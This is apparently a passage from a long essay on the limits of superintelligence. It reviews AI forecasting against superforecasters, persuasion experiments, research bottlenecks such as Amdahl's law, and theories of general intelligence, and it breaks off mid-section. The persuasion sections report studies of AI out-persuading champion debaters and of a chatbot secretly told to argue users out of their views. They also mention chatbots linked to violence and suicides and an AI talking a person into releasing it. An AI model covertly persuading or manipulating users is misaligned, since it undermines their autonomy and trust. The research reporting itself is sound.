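In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. If they double every two days, making the measurements a thousand times more precise delays the point at which the forecast becomes useless by about ten doublings, or 20 days. Making them a million times more precise delays it by only 40 days. Better measurements help even less in the real atmosphere, because errors at the scale of a single cloud grow much faster than errors at the scale of a storm. Meteorologists have usually estimated that the weather on a particular day can be forecast at most about two weeks ahead.

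AI weather models have extended useful forecasts by hours or days, not weeks. Google DeepMind's GenCast, published in December 2024, beat the leading European forecasting system on 97% of 1,320 measures, for forecasts up to 15 days ahead. In June 2025 the company reported that a newer model could locate a tropical cyclone five days ahead about as accurately as the European system could three and a half days ahead. The extra day and a half is valuable to anyone who has to evacuate a city, and it came largely from better use of existing weather records.

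Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim, atmospheric scientists at the University of Washington, tested whether two weeks is the limit for weather forecasts. They took another Google DeepMind model, GraphCast, and searched in hindsight for the starting conditions that would have given the best forecasts for 2020. With those conditions, its forecasts still had some skill more than 30 days ahead. Nobody can choose starting conditions this way in advance, and part of the gain came from compensating for GraphCast's errors, but the result is a reason to be careful about calling any forecasting limit final.

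Politics can also depend on tiny causes. George W. Bush won the presidency in 2000 by 537 votes in Florida, out of nearly six million, and a confusing ballot in one county probably lost his opponent more votes than that. No forecaster, however intelligent, could reasonably have been sure of that result a month earlier. But most elections are not so close, and it is much less clear how near people are to the limit of what can be predicted on ordinary questions.

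### AI against the best human forecasters

Testing an AI forecaster on past events is easiest, but the results are unreliable because the model may have read about the outcome during training, or its web search may return a page written after the event. Tests on events that have not happened yet are more trustworthy.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests models against human forecasters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that models cannot have seen the answers in training. The benchmark's dataset questions come automatically from records such as economic statistics, share prices and counts of armed conflicts. Its market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. The human standard is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records.

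Superforecasters used to be clearly more accurate than language models. Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put their lead over the best models at 0.017 Brier points, about as much as the models had gained in the previous year, and extrapolated that the two would draw level in November 2026. Four months earlier than that, in July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

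Seventeen systems were ahead of the superforecasters on a preliminary ranking that used only dataset questions. These questions suit machines because much of the work is looking up past figures and calculating how often something has happened before. Across all questions, the institute considered the results more consistent with a tie than with an AI lead.

The main weakness of this comparison is that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024. They and the latest models answered entirely different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Without that adjustment, a forecaster who faced mostly coin-flip questions, where the best expected score is 0.25, would look worse than one who faced near-certainties. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, complains in *Not So Fast* that every claim of a tie relies on how people performed two years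 ago. The company has an obvious commercial interest, but the institute itself warns that its method becomes less reliable over time.

Another problem with the market questions is that forecasters see the current market price before they answer. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found that none reliably beat the price they were given, after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A tie between two forecasters on these questions may show only that both stayed close to a good price. It could also mean that the price is near the limit of what anyone can predict, but ruling out a small edge over the price would take a very large number of questions.

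Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids both problems by having people and AI systems forecast the same new questions at about the same time. Its human team consists of ten "Pros" chosen for their records. In the spring 2026 tournament, the Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had an hour and a half. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. It used a separate set of questions to pick the ten best bots, then compared their combined forecast with that of the Pros. On yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome.

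The results of the summer tournament came out on 1 December in Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Tournament | Bot team's score against Pros | Probability bots gave to the actual outcome, relative to Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower |
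| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The last column converts each average score as if every question were yes-or-no, although some had numerical answers. In the summer, the Pros' lead was far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, but the best bot beat the other six Pros. More bots did not mean better forecasts, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

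Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest that people and machines enter together. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won it for the first time. While the contest was still running, de Neufville (2026) noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but he compared results like these to exhibition matches and did not think they proved AI was equal to people. A year earlier, he had written that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

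De Neufville thinks that AI forecasters generally have worse judgement than people but make up for it with speed. He estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's documents. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander described asking a similar system whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. It had started three assistants and read 16 websites within two minutes.

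Forecasting, like multiplication, may have little room for improvement in accuracy but a great deal in speed. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) points out that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to study a question. An organisation that could get forecasts of the same quality in an hour could ask hundreds of questions before making a decision, instead of one or two.

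### Are the best people close to the limit?

In his reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, published by the AI Futures Project, Alexander argued that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded a perfect Brier score, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had stopped exactly at the limit of what is possible.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that he had missed their point. They claim that forecasting needs relatively little computation, so a trained team with simple tools can make forecasts almost as accurate as the available data allow. They do not think biology fixes human ability. A modern forecaster has polls, statistics, training and software that nobody on the savanna had, and future forecasters will have better ones. They also said that irreducible error is not fixed, since better polling makes better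 forecasts possible.

This answer deals with the argument from evolution, but it makes the claim harder to test, because people who are allowed to use any AI as a tool can copy its forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor's original wording avoids this by allowing only "simple" tools. A stricter test, in *AI and Its Consequences*, compares AI with people who have no AI assistance. The difference between the two comparisons will grow as AI improves. In chess, people working with programs could once beat programs playing alone, but eventually the person could do no better than accept the program's move.

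If the best people were near a ceiling, they should all perform about equally well, as experts at tic-tac-toe do, so such bunching is a possible sign of a limit. Commenters on the AI Futures Project reply debated this. One argued that the best mathematician in a group keeps getting better as the group grows, which suggests that top ability is limited by how rarely genes and circumstances combine well, not by a ceiling. Another objected that Aristotle, Euler and Einstein seem about equally able even though the world's population grew enormously between their lifetimes. A third replied that this could reflect a limit on the size of human heads. Bunching among people is therefore weak evidence about what a machine could do.

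As of December 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction still holds. AI has caught up with the best human teams, but no live contest has shown it meaningfully ahead of them. The reasoning behind the prediction looks weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor thought speed would matter little outside tasks like chess, yet reading and calculating quickly seems to be what let AI catch up. If people really are near the limit, the bots' scores should now stay close to zero. Scores in two tournaments have been near zero, but that would also be true if the bots were about to move ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026, which would make ForecastBench a better test.

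None of these contests covers events far in the future. The questions in the spring tournament all resolved within about five months, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts years ahead, which long-range planning in a struggle for power would need.

### AI against champion debaters

Persuasion experiments usually measure how strongly people agree with a statement before and after somebody tries to change their minds. A control group has a conversation about something unrelated.

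Until recently, experiments comparing how well AI and people persuade did not show a clear AI advantage. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined earlier studies and found no consistent difference between the two. The results varied widely with the set-up. For example, models did better in a conversation than with a single message.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used newer models and much stronger human opponents. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the political topics. The debaters had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation, and the best one won £1,000. The other human persuaders were ordinary people and the top performers from a separate persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The text conversations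 typically lasted about 14 minutes.

| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion, on a 100-point scale | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching and spent about eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them. They could also see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their scores rose slightly, but chance could explain the increase. No individual persuader clearly beat the AI, and the best was about four points behind it. Among people who started out opposed to the position, the AI persuaded 48%, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders.

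People with more talent, training and preparation were more persuasive, but the gains became smaller, and human scores seemed to level off at about ten points. The AI moved opinions by about 13 points, so the debaters had reached a limit on human persuaders, not on how far a 14-minute conversation can change somebody's mind.

The AI seems to have won by saying more. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words per reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. So the AI's arguments were not noticeably better, word for word, than a well-prepared champion's. But this isn't very reassuring, because nobody who uses AI to persuade people has to limit it this way. The AI's lead might be smaller in a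 spoken conversation, since people can speak several times faster than the debaters typed.

It is less clear that more capable models are more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Kobi Hackenburg, compared 19 models in experiments with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more so. Both mattered more than making the model larger. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Their persuasiveness looks more like a special skill in producing relevant facts, or claims that sound like facts, than a direct result of greater intelligence.

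Much of the effect also wears off. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that 36% to 42% of the shift in opinion remained after a month. If the same share of a 13-point shift lasted, about five points would remain, which could still decide a close referendum.

### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

In these experiments, people agreed to talk about politics with someone who was trying to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with web search and other common features, and let 3,160 people get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to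 everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

The secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. Another group used the normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the effect would have been about 1 percentage point for the secret persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

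The chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, it had done so with only a third of the people in the secret persuasion group. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen, but the chatbot still never mentioned basic income to 40% of the group. In a separate test on the same platform, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. So the chatbot could still persuade people in secret once they were talking about the right subject.

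This is strong evidence that laboratory experiments overstate how much an ordinary chatbot could change political opinions. It is weaker evidence about groups that can start conversations, such as a campaign that sends millions of text messages. The experiment also had no human persuaders, so it measures the effect of AI persuasion but not how far AI could surpass people at it.

### Acting against one's own interests

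Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about getting people to harm their own interests, which people don't have to do to change an opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues came closest to testing it in their last experiment, where AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children, but the money came out of a £1 bonus. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a similar test with a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity willingly and the cost was small. That objection is reasonable, because someone who gives away a pound after a good argument may be acting on their own values, and would not necessarily hand over their savings or let a dangerous AI out of a secure computer.

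Outside the laboratory, a man who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 had discussed his plan with a chatbot, and families have linked several suicides to long conversations with chatbots. These cases suggest that chatbots can contribute to moving people toward violence or suicide, but they do not show that a chatbot is better at influencing people than a skilled human manipulator.

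The prediction about persuasion remains largely untested. AI has meaningfully outperformed trained people at changing political opinions by text, which is evidence against the general idea that people are near the limit of persuasion. But nobody has compared AI with trained people at getting someone to act seriously against their own interests, and an ethics committee probably wouldn't allow such a study.

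People can already be very persuasive, as fraudsters and cult leaders have shown. But a fraudster may need weeks of conversation to win one victim's trust, and can keep up only a limited number of conversations at once. An AI that was no more convincing than a human fraudster could hold a million at once.

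## How much does better thinking help when something else sets the pace?

A chemist who works out what to test next in a minute instead of a week still has to wait for the reaction to finish. The reaction is a bottleneck, a part of the job that better or faster thinking does not speed up. Bottlenecks can keep the benefit of intelligence small even if thinking itself could improve enormously. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967, when other engineers hoped to speed up programs by splitting the work among many processors. He pointed out that the part of a program that can't be split limits the gain.

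### Amdahl's law

If thinking takes up a share s of the time and becomes k times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

Suppose a project takes 100 days and half of them are spent thinking. Thinking ten times as fast cuts those 50 days to five, so the project takes 55 days and the speedup is about 1.8. Instant thinking would cut the project to 50 days, a speedup of 2.

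| Share of the time spent thinking | Speedup if thinking is 10 times faster | Speedup if thinking is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

A mind that already thinks ten times faster than a person would gain almost nothing from more speed on a task that is half thinking, but it could still gain a lot on one that is 99% thinking. Proving a theorem is nearly all thinking, which may be one reason AI has progressed faster in mathematics than in medicine.

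### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists often ask how much one more worker or machine would add if everything else stayed the same. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed asking the same about intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory waiting for its mice to age may gain little from a cleverer scientist.

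Amodei guessed at five things that limit what intelligence can do. The outside world moves at its own pace, as when cells grow or people answer messages. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, which has many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Laws and habits get in the way, which is part of why supersonic flight had so little impact despite working well. The last limit is physical law, the only one Amodei considers absolute. He expects intelligence to find ways around the others over time, for example by replacing an animal test with a new test on cells.

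For biology, he guessed that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten years, a tenfold speedup. By Amdahl's law, faster thinking alone could achieve this only if thinking now takes up at least 90% of the time, which is hard to believe of a field where animal experiments can take months and human ones years. So his forecast also depends on AI changing how biologists do research.

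Amodei's main argument is that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology, and that many of them could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei sees this delay as a sign that ingenuity was scarce. That is partly hindsight, because even a cleverer person in 1990 would first have needed the experiments that showed what CRISPR did.

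Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. Both average 100 years of progress per year, but ten years leaves time for many rounds of slow experiments, with a huge number running side by side in each round, while one year leaves time for only a few rounds.

### A formal bound for AI research

In AI research, the slow part may be whatever only people can do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives a limit on how much research a company could do even with unlimited computing power to run AI workers:

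R̄ = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)).

R̄ is the highest possible research output. L is the number of human researchers, which is also how much research they would do without AI. α is the share of research tasks that AI can do. σ, the elasticity of substitution, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far extra work on some tasks can make up for too little work on others. At σ = 0, the extra work doesn't help at all, just as spare wheels are no use to a car without an engine.

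Suppose a company has 100 researchers and AI can do 90% of the tasks. All 100 people can then move to the remaining 10%, so those tasks get ten times as much human work as before. If σ is 0, output rises at most tenfold, as in Amdahl's law with instant thinking and s = 0.9. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 2 and the limit is a hundredfold, because the abundant AI work on other tasks partly makes up for the shortage of people. If σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline value, the limit is about 370-fold. The limit therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody knows well. Published estimates for AI research range from no substitution to easy substitution.

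A real company would fall short of the hundredfold limit. With σ at 0.5 and enough computing power to match 9,900 researchers, the model gives a 55-fold gain. But the limit rises quickly as AI learns to do more tasks. If AI could do 95% of them instead of 90%, the limit would be 400-fold.

Tadepalli also asks whether AI research could keep accelerating with no additional people or computers. It did so in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability. In 80% of them, how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run was a tighter constraint than how quickly it learns new tasks. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which may be one of the biggest bottlenecks. It also treats an AI that does a task better than any person as equivalent to one that does it adequately at lower cost. That excludes an AI that needs far fewer experiments because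 it is so good at judging which ones to run.

### Shorter plans

Better thinking can change which steps a job needs. Steve Newman's essay for Second Thoughts illustrates this with an old puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles per hour each, while a fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles per hour until they meet. To find how far the fly goes, one can calculate each leg of its journey and add up an infinite series, or notice that the cyclists will meet in an hour, so the fly goes 15 miles. According to a well-known story, John von Neumann gave the answer immediately and, when asked about the trick, said he had summed the series. Thinking faster can make up for using a longer method when every step is a thought, but it would not help much if every step were a month-long experiment.

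In Newman's model, a worker's advantages multiply. Someone who finds a plan with half as many steps and does each step in half the time finishes four times as fast. A large project has plans within plans, so a twofold advantage at each of three levels would get it done eight times as fast.

Amdahl's law with a fixed s can understate the payoff from intelligence, because better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments a project needs. Suppose a project consists of ten rounds, each with a month of thinking and then a month-long experiment. Thinking is half the work, so even instant thinking only cuts the project from 20 months to 10. But if a better thinker needs just five rounds and also thinks ten times as fast, the project takes five and a half months, a speedup of 3.6. With instant thinking and two rounds, it takes two months, a speedup of 10. The fixed s describes the plan people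 use now, which they chose partly because thinking was slow and expensive. If a year's worth of thought took almost no time or money, it would make sense to do that much before every experiment.

A better idea can shorten even a step that involves no thinking. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. A drug with twice the effect usually needs about a quarter as many patients. Regulators cleared the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in about nine months, partly because the vaccines worked well and partly because so many people were catching the disease.

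Better choices can speed up research only to a limited extent. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) models a researcher who picks ideas to test from a pool. An ordinary researcher picks the best idea 10% of the time and otherwise picks at random, while a perfect one always picks the best. If a tenth of the ideas are good, the perfect researcher progresses 5.3 times as fast. If good ideas are extremely rare, the advantage approaches but never exceeds tenfold. Slow tests also hold back both researchers. In Luuk's simulations, the perfect researcher needed 9.4 units of time to finish when tests were quick and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long.

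But this ceiling exists because the researchers can only choose from the pool and cannot invent a better test. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 blood samples contains a virus. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. Mixing half the samples together and testing the mixture rules out 500 at once. Repeating this with the remaining samples finds the infected one in ten tests. Each test takes as long as before, but the search is about fifty times as fast.

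Newman did not know whether a superintelligent AI would make AI research three times or a thousand times as productive. The gain would be closer to three times if progress requires a long series of small results, each dependent on the one before, and closer to a thousand if people routinely miss breakthroughs they could have found in the data they already have. Nobody can yet say which is true of most fields, and the answer may well differ between them.

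### Seven hours a week

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. For someone who works 45 hours a week, this means doing the same work in about 38 hours, a speedup of about 1.2 times.

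Many of the scientists also said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, as one would expect if ideas had become easier to produce but experiments had not become easier to run. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to physical experiments and to checking results. A growing backlog isn't necessarily a bad sign, because a laboratory with time to test five ideas can pick better ones if it has 50 to choose from than if it has only five.

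*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. If a scientist spends most of the year at a laboratory bench, even perfect help with reading and writing can save only a small part of that year.

Surveys are good evidence of how much scientists use AI and where they feel held up, but weaker evidence of how much time it saves, because people can misjudge this badly. In an experiment in early 2025 by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, but people's estimates of the time they save may not have. Surveys about the future are weaker still.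 In the one described in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), respondents imagined a discovery that would take ten years without AI, then said whether AI would bring it sooner, so their answers measure optimism.

### What AI companies see in their own research

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

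The uneven rates matter because of Amdahl's law. Suppose a project is half monitoring and half writing that code, and that the agents' successes take no human time. People still have to do 21% of one half and 75% of the other, or 48% of the work, so the project goes at most 2.1 times as fast. If agents could do 79% of both halves, it could go 4.8 times as fast. The weakest skill limits the whole project's speed, so improving it would help far more than making the agents perfect at monitoring.

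These figures are good evidence that the agents improved quickly in seven months, but they do not show how much faster OpenAI's research is going. The company had to estimate how long each task would take a person, and researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the rates are weak evidence about the work they keep for themselves. Hours of agent work do not measure results either. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown substantially, which allows more experiments even if nobody thinks any better.

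Company records can still be a useful check on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time at work with the length predicted from benchmark scores. The predicted length was 33 times the actual length. Part of the gap may come from differences in how company records and benchmarks measure a task, but real work is also messier than a test, with unclear goals and other people's code.

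A convincing experiment would randomly assign similar projects to teams with and without AI, then count how many of each group's results held up. That would be expensive, and few companies would want to keep their best tools from half their researchers.

### Why the economy looks much the same

The economist Noah Smith raised the same puzzle about the whole economy on his blog Noahpinion in 2026, shortly after AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture. He wrote that superintelligence was already here by any reasonable definition, yet people still commuted to the same jobs and productivity growth was decent but not amazing.

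Smith discusses two explanations. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames bottlenecks, such as governance and other frictions. Others, including Chollet, suspect that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. Smith thinks they may be right, because data are limited and chaos can make it infeasible to learn more from them. If Teslo is right, faster approvals and more laboratories would bring large gains even with today's AI. If returns to intelligence have run out, these changes would help much less. In science, the growing backlogs favour Teslo's explanation, since they suggest that many good ideas have yet to be tested.

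It may also be too early to expect much. American factories began installing electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but at first many replaced the steam engine with one large motor and left everything else in place. The big gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the flow of work. Companies that use AI to do the old steps faster may be at a similar early stage.

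Smith sees three ways AI could make the economy far more productive even if it never becomes much more intelligent than people. One is that AI workers can be copied. Nobody knows how to raise the birth rate much, but a company that wants more AI workers can build another data centre. He compares this to finding a way to manufacture land in any city. Copies would not shorten a five-year trial, but they could run a thousand different trials at once if there were enough patients and staff. With robots, they could also take over some of the physical work that now sets the pace.

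Another is practical knowledge that no single person has. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith argues that rivals can't steal the method because it consists of countless small tricks spread among many employees, who don't always notice they are using them. An AI that watched a whole factory through cameras and sensors could collect such tricks and suggest improvements. This is still speculation, and each suggestion would need a trial on the production line, which could go no faster than the line runs. But the job plausibly requires attention to a vast amount of detail more than it requires brilliance.

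Smith's most ambitious idea is that the world contains "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for a person to grasp or explain but that a machine could use. Language may be an example. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules that would let a computer converse. Language models then learned to converse from examples, though no one can write down how they do it. Plasma or economies might have similar regularities, or they might be mostly chaotic.

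Smith attributes all three advantages to the ordinary strengths of computers, not to higher intelligence. That distinction depends partly on how intelligence is defined. Most people would call someone a genius if that person could hold a whole factory in mind and see patterns in it that no team of engineers could find.

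## Do people have one general ability, and does it carry across tasks?

Arguments about superintelligence often assume that a mind brilliant at science would also be brilliant at strategy, persuasion and anything else that brings power. Psychologists have spent more than a century measuring how strongly mental abilities correlate in people. They have found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but that practice at one task seldom makes people better at other tasks.

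### Spearman's school marks

Charles Spearman's *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904) compared how pupils at a preparatory school ranked in their lessons, in music and in telling two musical tones apart. Every pair of rankings was positively correlated. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement, French and classics correlated at 0.83, English and mathematics at 0.64, and even mathematics and telling tones apart at 0.45.

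Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and hundreds of later studies with many kinds of test have found it too. Pupils who were good at Latin might instead have been worse at algebra, since time spent on one is time not spent on the other.

Spearman also noticed a regularity in the sizes of the correlations. If one common factor is the only reason that marks go together, the correlation between two subjects is the product of their loadings, where a subject's loading is the degree to which it depends on that factor. Any four subjects can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the two pairs' correlations should give the same answer each time. For classics, French, English and mathematics, Spearman's figures give 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which are close but not equal.

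Spearman concluded that different intellectual activities all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", which he called general intelligence and psychologists now call *g*. He left open whether it was one function or several, and he wanted much more evidence before anyone accepted the theory as a general principle.

Noisy measurements make correlations look weaker than they are, so Spearman used an estimate of the noise to correct his figures. The corrected correlation between general intelligence and general skill at telling sensations apart was 1.01 in one school and 1.04 in another. No true correlation can exceed 1, so the correction was imprecise. Spearman still averaged these figures with other estimates and concluded that the two abilities corresponded completely.

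### How three tests produce a general factor

Three tests are enough to show how factor analysis summarises correlated scores. Scale each test to have a variance of 1, and let every pair correlate at 0.5. The total variance is 3. The single weighted sum that captures as much of it as possible, known as the first principal component, is here just the three scores added together and divided by √3. Its variance is

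(1 + 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.5) / 3 = 2,

so one number holds two thirds of all the variation in three tests.

Part of that is arithmetic, because even if the three tests were completely unrelated, each would make up a third of the total variance, and the first component would hold that much. With ten tests that all correlate at 0.5, the first component's share is 55%, and it approaches 50% as more such tests are added. A factor model, which counts only the variation that tests share, gives 50% for any number of such tests.

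The choice of method matters with real data too. De la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, analysed seven short tests from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The first component accounted for 36% of the variance, but in a factor model, *g* accounted for only 27%. Over half of the variation in a typical test is therefore unrelated to the general factor, so a person's abilities can be quite uneven.

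Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical summary of test scores, from psychological *g*, a single mental capacity that makes the scores correlate. Nobody seriously disputes psychometric *g*. Psychologists disagree about whether *g* is like temperature, which makes the mercury in a thermometer rise, or like a share index, which summarises share prices but does not make them rise.

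### The same correlations without a general ability

Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, showed in 1916 that correlations like Spearman's could arise without a general ability. In his model, the mind has many small independent elements, or "bonds", and each test draws on a random selection of them.

Suppose there are 1,000 elements and each test uses a random half. Two tests then share about 250 of their 500 elements. A score is the sum of the elements its test uses, so the expected correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the number each test uses, 250/500 = 0.5. More generally, if two tests use fractions p₁ and p₂ of the elements, the expected correlation is √(p₁p₂). Three tests that each use a random half give exactly the table in the last example, and the first component accounts for two thirds of the variance.

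No element has to be common to all the tests. With ten tests, only about one element in 1,000 is likely to appear in every one. With 20 tests, almost certainly none would, but the general factor would still be as large as before.

Krakauer notes that the *g* factors from quite different sets of tests correlate above 0.95, which many people take as a sign that the factors measure something real. Thomson's model also produces high correlations of this kind. If two sets of 20 tests share no tests, but each test uses a random half of the model's elements, the total scores on the two sets should correlate at 0.95.

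Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson's theory still contains general ability under another name. If any element can help with any test, each is a small piece of general ability, and the fraction of elements a test uses plays the same role as its loading on *g*. The objection is fair as algebra, but it matters less for raising the ability, because a single capacity could be improved in one place, while 1,000 independent elements would each have to be improved separately. Tredoux also points out that the steps of a hard problem depend on one another, so using more elements would not be enough to solve it.

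Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed a third explanation in 2006, which they called mutualism. Abilities start out unrelated but help one another grow, as when a larger vocabulary makes reasoning easier and better reasoning helps a child to work out new words. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, describe this with equations that ecologists use for species that benefit each other. Once growth has finished, the level of each ability is

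xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

Kᵢ is the level that ability i would have reached alone, which depends on genes and environment. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j contributes to ability i. If there are three abilities with unrelated K's, and each adds a fifth of its own level to each of the others, their final levels correlate at exactly 0.5. So one common cause, random overlap and mutual help can all produce the same table of correlations, and nobody can tell from the table alone which one did. *Measuring mental capacity* likewise calls Spearman's and Thomson's models statistically indistinguishable.

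### Attention as a bottleneck

Thomson never specified what his elements were. In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory, which fills that gap with findings about working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues argue in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021) that a typical test question needs some processes specific to its subject, such as picturing a shape, and some that control attention, such as ignoring distractions or keeping a goal in mind. Many kinds of question need the attention processes, so these are the most widely shared, though no single process is necessary for every kind.

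Strength in one kind of process cannot make up for weakness in another, because the formula multiplies the chances of getting through each part to give the chance of a correct answer. Someone with a 90% chance of handling the spatial part of a puzzle and a 50% chance of keeping track of the steps solves it 45% of the time. Perfect spatial ability would raise that only to 50%, because the attention needed to keep track of the steps would still be the limit.

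The theory explains why working memory and reasoning scores are so closely related, but Conway and colleagues acknowledge that they have not said exactly which attention processes matter. Their simulation also did not match the three existing data sets they compared it with. They blame this largely on common laboratory tests of attention, which measure differences between people poorly.

### Genes and brain damage

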